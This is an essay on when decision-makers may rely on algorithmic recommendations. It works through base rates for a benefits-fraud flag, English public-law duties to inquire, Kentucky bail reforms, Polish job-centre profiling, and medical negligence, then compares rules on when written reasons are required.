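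A system can also be accurate about something other than what its label suggests. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Wu and Zhang reported that the network distinguished the two groups about 95% of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result apparently reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily by choosing the data and the settings.

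Medicine has a less outlandish version of the problem. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. A review of these systems found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most were presented as the same widely accepted definition but were different interpretations of it, which often left out urine output, its most informative element. A doctor who sees "acute kidney injury likely" therefore can't tell how serious the predicted condition is or whether to treat it. The benefits officer is in the same position until somebody tells her what "wrong" meant in the old records.

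### Claims like this one

The 24.6% is an average over one year's claims in one agency. Suppose a specialist team, which receives only suspicious cases, uses the same system. If 2,000 of its 10,000 claims are wrong, and the system still flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, it will flag 1,600 wrong claims and 400 correct ones. 80% of its flags will then be right, even though the software hasn't changed. An officer who learned to trust flags on the specialist team would be badly mistaken to trust them as much in the general office.

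An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 650 flags fell on people who, like the cleaner, have several employers, and only ten of those claims were wrong. A flag on such a person would be right 10% of the time, against 27% for everyone else. The agency would not see this unless it broke the figures down by group. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the British Department for Work and Pensions analysed its Advances Model this way. The model picks out benefit claims for referral, and the department found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. A disparity means that officers should not apply the overall figure to every claimant, though it doesn't by itself prove that the referrals were mistaken.

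Medical systems often perform differently in a new place. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications, describes a system that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes. The system outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

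Time can have the same effect. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that correctly treats doubtful scans as more serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep doing this, and some patients will have surgery they don't need. This overtreatment is hard to notice because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success.

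### What the officer knows about this claim

A fact can defeat a recommendation by showing that it is wrong, as when the payslips prove that the cleaner declared everything he earned. A fact can also remove the reason for trusting the recommendation without showing that it is wrong, as when the officer learns that one employer sent the tax authority faulty figures last month. She then still does not know whether the cleaner hid wages, but she knows that the flag is very weak evidence that he did.

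The premise about what the officer knows has to mean that she has found nothing to defeat the recommendation after a reasonable look. Otherwise she could satisfy it by knowing nothing. If the payslips are in the file and she has not opened them, she can't count her ignorance in the flag's favour.

Sometimes a reasonable check of an AI's output takes only a minute. When West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a match in Birmingham in November 2025, the intelligence included an earlier match between the club and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented it, according to an official interim report described in Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*. The false match was only one detail in a larger dossier, and anyone could have caught it by checking a list of fixtures. Copilot's general reliability, however high, was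 not a reason to skip that check.

In the benefits case, checking one document changes the odds considerably. Suppose the system reads the wages that employers report but not the payslips, which the agency stores as scanned images. The officer compares the payslips with the income the claimant declared. The agency has found that the two disagree in 70% of flagged claims that are wrong and in 7% of flagged claims that are correct. So 112 of the 160 wrong claims have a mismatch, and about 34 of the 490 correct ones. If she finds a mismatch, the chance that the claim is wrong is

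112 / (112 + 34) ≈ 77%.

Odds give the same result. Before she opens the payslips, the odds that the claim is wrong are 160 to 490, or about 0.33. A mismatch is ten times as common among wrong claims as among correct ones, so finding one multiplies the odds by ten, to about 3.3, which is a probability of roughly 77%.

If the payslips agree with the declaration, 48 wrong claims and about 456 correct ones remain, so the chance that the claim is wrong falls to about 10%. This group includes the cleaner whose employer paid late.

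The calculation holds if the agency measured the 70% and 7% among flagged claims. If it measured them across all claims, the officer must also assume independence, meaning that mismatches are equally common in flagged and unflagged claims, both among wrong claims and among correct ones. This assumption fails if the flag and the mismatch reflect the same thing. For example, if the developer updates the system to read payslips too, it will flag many correct claims because of a mismatch. If 35% of flagged correct claims have a mismatch and the other figures stay the same, finding one raises the chance that the claim is wrong to only about 40%. If the system flags only claims with a mismatch, finding one tells the officer nothing new, and she counts the same evidence twice if she takes it as confirming the flag.

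Whether 77% is enough to stop the payment depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the agency thinks that stopping a correct claim is three times as bad as paying a wrong one, it should stop a payment only when the chance that the claim is wrong exceeds 75%. A mismatch is just above that threshold, and the flag alone is far below it. But the officer could also ask the man about the mismatch before she decides, which would take a few days at most. And the agency's rule requires that he earned wages he didn't declare, whereas the 77% describes a group of claimants, about a quarter of whom had no undeclared wages.

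### Decisions an official has to make herself

Even an excellent recommendation is not a sufficient reason if the law requires the official's own judgment. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sets out the English rules. When Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person generally may not delegate it. An official with a discretion must not fetter it by applying a policy so rigidly that she refuses to consider an unusual case. She may take advice, provided the adviser does not dictate the result. In one case, a Home Secretary erred by acting as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others.

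Sales thinks that a public body can lawfully use a system as an aid if the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. He doubts that systems are suited, at least for now, to evaluative questions such as whether a person is of good character. He acknowledges that a system can apply a policy consistently across far more cases than any official could compare, and that consistency is itself a value in public administration. But the courts have refused to let authorities pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases.

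The same limit applies outside public law, because a prediction rarely settles what to do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the risk rises. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects that only a real infection would justify. Both groups may accept the prediction, and both think they are putting safety first. A doctor's reason for treating or waiting has to include how she weighed the danger of infection against the side effects, because the system only predicts the infection.

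### Reliability or understanding

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a decision-maker can have good reason to rely on a system she does not understand, but philosophers disagree about this.

The most developed defence of the idea is computational reliabilism. It is based on process reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who believes that two and two make four because they counted is justified, even if they cannot explain why, because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Durán and Formanek, applies the theory to computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma extend it to medical AI. They argue that if a reliable system calculates a dose of chemotherapy, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose is right without seeing how the system arrived at it.

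The obvious question is how staff could know that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from the earlier work:

- verification and validation, which means comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the subject or is only a by-product of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
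- the judgment of experts

None of these indicators requires anyone to inspect the system's internal workings. In a later chapter, Durán sorts them into technical performance, scientific practice and social checks such as acceptance by a competent community. He also explains how he can defend reliability and still reject the face classifier. A high accuracy score is at most one indicator, and no body of knowledge about crime supported that classifier.

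Durán and Jongsma also argue against demanding transparency. If a second program explains the results of the first, we need a reason to trust the second program, which may ignore variables that mattered or group cases misleadingly. A third program would raise the same doubt. This is a good argument against relying on explanation software alone, but it does not apply to systems simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

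In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London gives a different argument for reliability. He argues that medicine itself often can't meet the standard that some set for trust, which is justification from the field's principles, including its knowledge of causes. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he points out that doctors often don't know how a disease develops or why a treatment works, and that rigorous testing is frequently a better guide than the theory offered to explain it. Preferring less accurate tools also harms patients, because missed diagnoses and false alarms cause illness and death that better tools would prevent. Pierce and colleagues add the example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked.

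Critics answer that drugs and algorithmic systems are different kinds of thing. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many systems change as they take in new data, and as Véliz and colleagues put it, how they work "depends on us". Drug trial results also usually carry over to another hospital better than the results of testing a system. Blackman and Veerapen accept that this is a problem but do not think explanations are the solution. A doctor can compare her patient with the people in the system's training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. For that she needs the developer to be open about the data and testing, rather than an explanation of each output. A system can also give a sensible-sounding explanation for a wrong answer.

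Another objection is that a recommendation may depend on hidden value judgments. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that recommends a certain course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may assume that a longer life is worth more pain, and neither doctor nor patient can tell whether it does. Durán and Jongsma had partly anticipated this objection. They blame the lack of choice and suggest that such a system should rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects. That helps, but a ranking also depends on some criterion, and somebody should tell the patient whether that criterion is survival or something else.

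Some critics doubt that accuracy and understanding compete. Rudin, a computer scientist, denies that the most opaque systems are necessarily the most accurate, since some owe their results to fitting the test data too closely. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* makes the more practical point that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and the more accurate system helps no one if they don't use it.

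Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus in the literature and no trend towards one, but the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma concede that transparency contributes to reliability. In one sentence they even call it necessary, which Véliz and colleagues reasonably find hard to square with the rest of the article. In a later reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that a physician need not be a programmer, but must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure and understand the input data and their quality. Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy is enough to treat today's patient, while causal explanation mainly serves future ones, but they also insist that the doctor know exactly what the system predicts.

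The benefits figures show another difficulty for reliabilism. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If "flag" and "no flag" both count as outputs, the agency's system is right 94.7% of the time. Taken literally, the definition then implies that the officer is justified in believing a flag, even though three out of four flags are wrong. A reliabilist can reply that the relevant process is flagging, or flagging people with several employers. That reply is right, but it means that nobody can say whether a system is reliable without first specifying which outputs and which cases they mean. Philosophers call this the generality problem, a long-standing objection to process reliabilism.

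The defence of reliability as a sufficient reason is strongest where the aim is a good outcome that someone can later observe, as in much of medicine. It is weaker for benefits decisions, where the officer applies a rule to facts that the claimant is entitled to dispute. Even if a flag were right 99% of the time, the claimant could not learn from it which wages he is supposed to have hidden. The officer therefore needs to understand the grounds for her decision, which are the wages and the rule rather than the workings of the model.

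### An expert, a laboratory test and a colleague

People who defend following a system's recommendation often compare the system to a source that everyone already relies on. These comparisons are mainly useful for showing which conditions must be met before it makes sense to rely on a source.

A flag is most like a laboratory test. Doctors act on tests whose chemistry they have forgotten, and those tests also produce many false alarms when a condition is rare. But a good laboratory can say what its test measures and how often it errs, and it checks its equipment against known samples. An agency could do the equivalent by regularly testing the system on claims that staff have already checked. If it does not, its officers are not justified in treating the flag like a blood result. A blood test also usually gives the doctor information that is not in her notes. The system may use much of the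 same file as the officer, so she can end up counting the same evidence twice.

An expert can answer questions. If an accountant told the officer that the claim looked wrong, she could reply that one employer had paid late and ask whether that changed his opinion. He might ask for the payslips, change his mind, or say that he had never dealt with cleaners who work for several firms. A scoring system cannot respond in any of these ways. A chatbot will reply, but if it changes its answer when challenged, that does not show that the first answer was wrong or that the new one is right.

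The officer may reasonably accept a colleague's word that he has telephoned an employer, because the colleague has observed something she has not and will have to answer for it if he made it up. His general impression that the claim "looks wrong" deserves less weight. A model trained on the office's old decisions resembles that impression, averaged over many colleagues. If the colleague and the model agree, the officer should remember that the model learned from records supplied by people like him, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

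### Company directors and AI advice

Company law has fairly detailed rules on when a person may rely on someone else's advice, because directors do so constantly. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) compares the rules in the United States and Germany and examines whether they suit AI.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or committees. They may also rely on an outsider if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care. These conditions resemble the premises about reliability and similar cases. For example, a director may trust a tax lawyer about tax but not about the strength of a bridge.

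German courts demand more of directors who rely on expert advice. In a leading case, a company increased its capital in a way that courts later held to be illegal. The executive board argued that it had relied on a lawyer, who sat on the company's supervisory board and whose firm was working on the transaction. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that defence. It held that directors bear the risk of misunderstanding the law even if they are not lawyers, and that they must check whether an expert's opinion is plausible in light of their own knowledge and experience.

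Langenbucher argues that AI fits neither the rules for tools nor those for experts. The law has always assumed that directors remain responsible for a decision made with a calculator or spreadsheet, so long as the tool is up to standard and they use it properly. When directors consult human experts, the law relies on critical conversation between them. Suppose a board asks an AI system what price the company's shares would fetch on the stock exchange, and a director suspects that the training data do not suit a company like hers. She could raise that suspicion with a banker and hear why it does or does not matter. An opaque system may give her no answer, and a more explainable one may list variables that look convincing while the mistake lies elsewhere.

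If the finance director presented the AI forecast as part of his own report, section 141(e) would probably protect the other directors, since they would be relying on an officer of the company. But somebody would still have to ask him how he checked the forecast, and "it came from the system" would be no better an answer from him than from the other directors.

Langenbucher does not want to discourage boards from using AI, which may predict better than older methods. She suggests that the duty of care should depend on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of its core the board hands over. A board that takes an idea for a new antibiotic from a system can treat the chance of failure as an ordinary business risk. A board is in a weaker position if it doubts a candidate for a board seat but appoints them because the system ranked them first. The comparison with public officials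 is limited because company law lets directors follow their instincts and take risks with shareholders' money, while an official has no similar freedom to risk a claimant's rent.

### The Tameside duty

English public law approaches the same problem through the duty to inquire, known as the Tameside duty after a case the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. The education minister thought the plan unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to drop it. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so his order was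 unlawful.

An agency that buys a system because of the 94.7% figure makes a similar mistake. The figure is relevant, but the agency has not found out how often a flag is right, which it needs to know if its officers will act on flags.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, December 2026) argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the Tameside duty of reasonable inquiry should extend beyond the facts of the case to the suitability and reliability of the system. How far it extends depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. The duty still applies when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, whereas the safeguards in the UK's data protection law do not. The law firm Browne Jacobson has likewise warned local authorities that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good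 they are.

A court may not accept Huq's argument. The duty is also less demanding than its name suggests. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, and the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. A court does not intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible. But the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant facts.

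The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests that courts should review such decisions more closely where the use of AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the ordinary test can already be strict enough, because information about the system becomes central to a rational decision when the authority relies on it heavily. The system's error rate hardly matters if the officer treats a flag as a prompt to read the payslips before deciding, but it matters more than anything else if she stops payments on flags alone.

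Huq's reply works for agencies that made no inquiries. The harder case is an agency that read the developer's test results from another country but never tested the system on the claims it handles. A court applying the ordinary test might well find that careless but not irrational, whereas Craig's approach would give the claimant a better chance. In his lecture, Sales said that courts should ask whether the human decision-maker considered the system's accuracy "in the live environment", the link between its inputs and the purpose of the decision, and the importance of factors it leaves out. A judge who took that list seriously would probably end up close to Craig's position, even under the ordinary test.

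The authority can investigate a model's training data once and tell its staff what it found. An individual officer can't do this between claims, and nothing in *Tameside* suggests that she must.

### Questions to settle before relying on a system

The deployer should answer the first four questions before anyone uses the system, and again when the system or the caseload changes. The decision-maker has to answer the rest in each case.

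1. **What exactly does the system predict?** "Risk" is not an answer. "Staff later recorded an overpayment of any size" is.
2. **When it gives this output, how often is it right?** The deployer needs this figure separately for each output, and a random check of unflagged cases to find out what the system misses.
3. **On whose cases did somebody measure that, and when?** A figure from another agency, or from before a change in the benefit rules, may not apply. The deployer should also look for groups of people for whom the figure is much lower.
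4. **Which facts has the system already used?** Staff need the list so that they know which checks would give them new information.
5. **What in this case could show that the recommendation is wrong, and has the decision-maker looked at it?** If she can't get at the evidence, she should find out who can.
6. **Does the decision include a judgment that the law or her profession leaves to her?** She must then make it herself, however good the prediction is.
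7. **How bad would a mistake be for the person affected, and could she undo it?** A telephone call to the claimant needs much less support than a stopped payment.
8. **Could she state her reason without mentioning the system?** If not, she should be able to explain why its record justifies following it in this case. When nobody can tell her what that record is, the flag gives her a reason to open the file and nothing more.

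## Choosing between following and departing when only departures need reasons

An officer may read the payslips and conclude that the flag is probably wrong. She still has to decide whether to depart from it, and a one-sided reason rule requires extra writing only if she does. The rule may come from a statute, a field in the software or a habit among colleagues.

### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a state pretrial officer interviews the defendant and telephones a judge within 24 hours. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers used a twelve-question checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. A total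 of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the risk level but not the total.

In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. A judge who wanted to set money bail anyway had to give a reason. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. If a recommendation only tells a judge how risky somebody is, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. Albright's alternative theory is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. In her model, the judge compares two expected costs:

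- Releasing the defendant costs the probability of misconduct times the blame for it.
- Setting money bail costs the probability that the defendant stays in jail times the blame for that.

Judges choose the option that is less burdensome to them. When a released defendant commits a crime, judges can share the blame with the legislature if it recommended release. This makes release less burdensome, which should lead judges to choose it more often.

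Data from about 131,000 cases fit the second theory. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, before and after the law. In that comparison, the recommendation added about 6 percentage points to a rate of 16%.

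These estimates may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably ignored until then. After adjusting for this, Albright puts the effect at 30–40% for defendants near the line. She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge would have known they were low risk, but the law still raised their rate of release without money bail by about 15 points.

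The study can't show how much the demand for reasons contributed, because the law introduced the demand and the recommendation together. The demand was also very light, since a judge could satisfy it by saying "flight risk" on the telephone. Departures remained common. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The Intercept (2020) reports that the law professor Megan Stevenson found that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by early 2016. It adds that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

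A Kentucky judge who follows the recommendation releases the defendant, while one who departs from it may keep the defendant in jail. The law therefore requires a reason for the decision that hurts the defendant, which would be sensible even without a checklist. In the benefits office, however, following the flag hurts the claimant, because he loses his money.

### Unemployment profiles in Poland

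Polish job centres asked counsellors for reasons only when they departed from the software's result, though following it could do harm. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, the centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that each profile depended on a score from 24 questions with fixed answers. The software filled in eight from existing records, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, and a counsellor entered the rest. The counsellor could change the profile, but the software recorded the change, and the job centre expected a typed justification.

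The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns on surveillance, reported that counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. They left the rest alone despite widespread dissatisfaction with profiling. In a government evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

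The typed justification is one possible explanation for the low figure. Another is that counsellors with a queue outside the door did not have time to question each profile. Counsellors who disliked where an interview was heading could also have picked different answers, which the software would not have counted as a change. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how far counsellors agreed with the system. Profiling ended because of a legal challenge, not because counsellors lacked freedom. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Court mainly on the ground that parliament should have specified in statute which data the tool could use.

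Kentucky and Poland both required reasons for departures, yet the median Kentucky judge departed in most cases and Polish counsellors almost never did. Judges are used to making their own decisions, and giving a two-word reason over the telephone took little effort. A counsellor is a junior employee who leaves a typed record that a manager can look up. The effect of a one-sided rule on decisions seems to depend less on its wording than on who has to give the reason and what happens to it afterwards.

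### Workplaces that expect agreement

Some workplaces treat departures this way although no statute requires it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the systems they used. Six were doctors, who saw checking and overruling the system as an ordinary part of the job. Five worked in banking, where the system approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the result to customers. The researchers call the other five the management group, though it included two crew members at a chain, along with a recruiting director and a supply chain analyst. This group had to justify departing from a recommendation but needed to give little explanation for following one. The recruiting director said that once the recommendation has appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

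Five interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers also put advisory systems in the management group partly because departing from them required justification, so the whole group would be expected to share the pattern. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. The supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignore the system disrupt everyone else's work. That is a fair reason to expect an explanation for departing from a shared schedule, but it does not apply to a benefits claim, where one officer's departure doesn't affect her colleagues' cases. Pressure to follow can also fade, as it did in Kentucky. One crew member said that staff follow the system for a while after a visitor comes to check on them, then go back to doing what they want.

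### What a departure costs the officer

A hypothetical example shows how a one-sided rule can change decisions even when nobody intends it to. Suppose the benefits officer considers only the burdens on herself, which she scores on a single scale. She scores the blame for following a wrong flag at 5 and the blame for departing from a correct one at 20, because people would ask why she ignored the warning. She scores the time and trouble of filling in the departure form at 3.

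Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the flag is wrong. Following costs her 5*p* on average, and departing costs her 3 + 20(1 − *p*). She therefore departs only if

3 + 20(1 − *p*) < 5*p*, which means *p* > 23/25 = 92%.

In the earlier example, the chance that a flag was wrong was about 90% if the payslips matched the claimant's declaration. That is still below 92%, so this officer stops the man's payment even though she thinks he is about 90% likely to be honest, and nobody will ask her for a reason.

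The agency can change the form, the blame or both:

| Who fills in the form | Blame for wrongly following / wrongly departing | She departs if the chance that the flag is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who depart | 5 / 20 | 92% |
| Everyone | 5 / 20 | 80% |
| Only those who depart | 20 / 20 | 57.5% |
| Everyone | 20 / 20 | 50% |

With these figures, blame affects the officer's choice more than the form does. If an agency makes everyone fill in the form and changes nothing else, officers will still follow flags that they think are 79% likely to be wrong. But a longer form could end departures altogether. If the burden of filling it in were 6 instead of 3, and only those who depart had to do so, the officer would follow a flag even when she was certain it was wrong, because the blame for following it is only 5.

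Even the 50% in the last row is right only if both mistakes do equal harm. If stopping a correct claim is three times as bad as paying a wrong one, as assumed earlier, the agency should want its officers to depart whenever the flag has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. To get that result from an officer who thinks only of blame, the agency would have to use the same form for both choices and blame her three times as much for wrongly following as for wrongly departing, and few managers do anything like this.

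The numbers are invented, and real officers also care about claimants. But Albright gives examples of people who faced, or feared, worse consequences for departing from the advice. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist wondered how anyone could let a person go after a system had labelled them high risk.

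As McKay points out, some mistakes are also easier to see than others. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails somebody who would have behaved well. Blame therefore falls mostly on lenient mistakes, which puts pressure on officials to be strict. A recommendation to be lenient, as in Kentucky, works against this pressure, while a flag on a benefits claim adds to it. The claimant can complain, but having just lost his income, he may not have the time or money to prove that the officer was wrong.

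### Doctors who follow and doctors who depart

Doctors have a reason to worry about both choices, because a patient who comes to harm can sue over either one.

Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, English law does not treat a doctor who chose wrongly as negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also be logically defensible. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to systems that diagnose better than the average doctor. She argues that doctors have no general duty to follow such a system, because its better average does not show that it would have done better than a particular doctor with a particular patient.

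Berz thinks a departure calls for a clinically reasoned explanation once three conditions hold:

- It is lawful and clinically appropriate to use the system for this patient.
- A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced its output.

The explanation could be something about the patient or a known limitation of the tool. Berz is stricter about a doctor who refuses to use an endorsed and transparent tool at all. The doctor would need more than unease, such as evidence that the training data were biased.

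A doctor who follows an endorsed system usually acts reasonably, but Berz describes several exceptions. The doctor may be negligent if they used the system outside its intended scope, if nobody had validated it for patients like this one, or if they ignored conflicting evidence. Some imaging systems highlight the part of a scan that most influenced the result. If that part does not fit the suspected diagnosis, the doctor should check by ordinary methods. If a life is at stake and the system gives no discernible rationale, the doctor may have to investigate further before relying on it. If an examination or a laboratory test independently confirms the output, relying on it is reasonable even when nobody can explain it.

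Berz's scheme is still slightly one-sided, because only departing from an endorsed tool automatically calls for an explanation. She offsets this by asking for notes that show how the doctor came to accept, modify or set aside the tool's output.

In the United States, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen tried to predict how courts will treat these cases. They ask whether the system recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right, and whether the doctor followed it. The answers form eight combinations, four of which end in harm to the patient. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) compares the predictions with an experiment by Tobia and colleagues (2021), in which 2,000 American adults judged simulated malpractice claims.

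| The system recommended | The recommendation was | The doctor | Price, Gerke and Cohen predict | The mock jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejected it | Liability | Agreed |
| Standard care | Wrong | Followed it | No liability | Judged doctors less harshly for accepting standard advice |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejected it | No liability | Gave mixed answers |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Followed it | Liability | Leaned towards no liability |

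The scholars predict that doctors are safe as long as they give standard care, whatever the system recommends. In the experiment, following standard advice protected doctors, but when the advice was unusual, rejecting it did not clearly protect them and following it may not have hurt them. A doctor who expected jurors to judge like the experiment's participants would therefore have a reason to follow the system in every row of the table. However, Rowland and colleagues call the predictions speculative until there is case law, and people who judge a simulated claim do not hear witnesses or argue with other jurors.

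Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors sided with the patient more often if a system had detected the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both cases, but the system's warning made it look worse, which resembles the unequal blame in the constructed example. Telling the jurors how often the system was wrong tended to weaken the effect. A hospital that measures how often each alert is right therefore also helps its doctors defend a reasonable departure.

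### Why departures may deserve more suspicion

Defenders of one-sided rules can answer that departures are the more suspect choice, and they have good evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using courts' nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

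Some departures are also unfair. The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. In an earlier version of her paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation to release defendants helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to it. Given these findings, one could reasonably want judges to explain themselves before they depart.

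I would not conclude from this that only departures need reasons.

Kentucky, where the findings on race come from, already required judges to give a reason for departing, and "flight risk" was enough. Requiring reasons improves departures only if somebody reads the reasons and can object to bad ones.

In the constructed example, the rule also discourages the wrong people. The officer departs if she is more than 92% sure, whether or not she has good grounds. A careful colleague who has checked the payslips and is 90% sure will follow the flag, while a careless one who is certain after a glance will depart. The rule reduces the number of departures but may not improve their quality.

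How suspicious a departure is also depends on the system. The bail algorithm did better than most judges who overrode it, but about one judge in ten did no worse than the algorithm, so a court that discouraged every override would lose some good ones. The benefits flag is wrong three times in four, so an officer should depart from most flags, and one who rarely does has more to explain.

### Four rules compared

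An agency or hospital can require reasons for departures only, for every decision, for adverse decisions only, or whenever the person and the system initially disagreed. The last option adapts a proposal for medical diagnosis by the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel. In their proposal, the doctor makes a diagnosis before consulting the system. If they agree, the doctor can go ahead. If they disagree, a second doctor gives an opinion.

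The four rules require very different amounts of writing. If officers decide all 10,000 claims from the earlier example correctly, they stop payment on the 160 wrong claims that the system flagged and the 40 that it missed, and they set aside the 490 flags on correct claims.

| Reasons required for | Claims with written reasons | What nobody has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Departures only | 530 | The 160 payments stopped after a flag |
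| Every decision | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Adverse decisions only | 200 | The 490 flags that officers set aside |
| First disagreements | 530 if officers were right from the start, more if some changed their minds after seeing the output | Payments stopped where officer and system agreed from the start |

The departures-only rule works badly here because most of the 530 explanations it requires concern people who kept their money, while it requires none for four out of five people who lost theirs. Requiring reasons for every decision closes that gap, but an officer who has to justify 9,310 routine payments will soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

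Requiring reasons only for adverse decisions focuses the effort on cases where somebody has been harmed, and much of the law already works this way, including the American rules on credit refusals. But the agency would lose the reasons for setting aside 490 flags, from which it could learn what is wrong with the system. It could instead ask for a full reason whenever an officer stops a payment and a single line whenever she sets a flag aside, which would mean 690 notes, most of them very short.

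This works less well in medicine, where it is often unclear which decision is the adverse one, since an unnecessary operation and a missed tumour can both do serious harm. Kempt and Nagel's approach suits doctors better. It also covers the doctor who reaches the right diagnosis but gives way when the system disagrees. The departures-only rule misses this case because the record shows only that the doctor followed the recommendation.

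The approach has its own drawbacks. The doctor has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the output, and a second opinion takes up another doctor's time. Berz adds that the second doctor may bring in further subjectivity. She suggests automatic referral to a human reviewer in high-stakes fields such as cancer and emergency care, particularly when the system reports low confidence or high risk. She also considers telling the patient about the disagreement and deciding together, but warns that it is unfair to ask patients to choose between two authorities they aren't equipped to assess.

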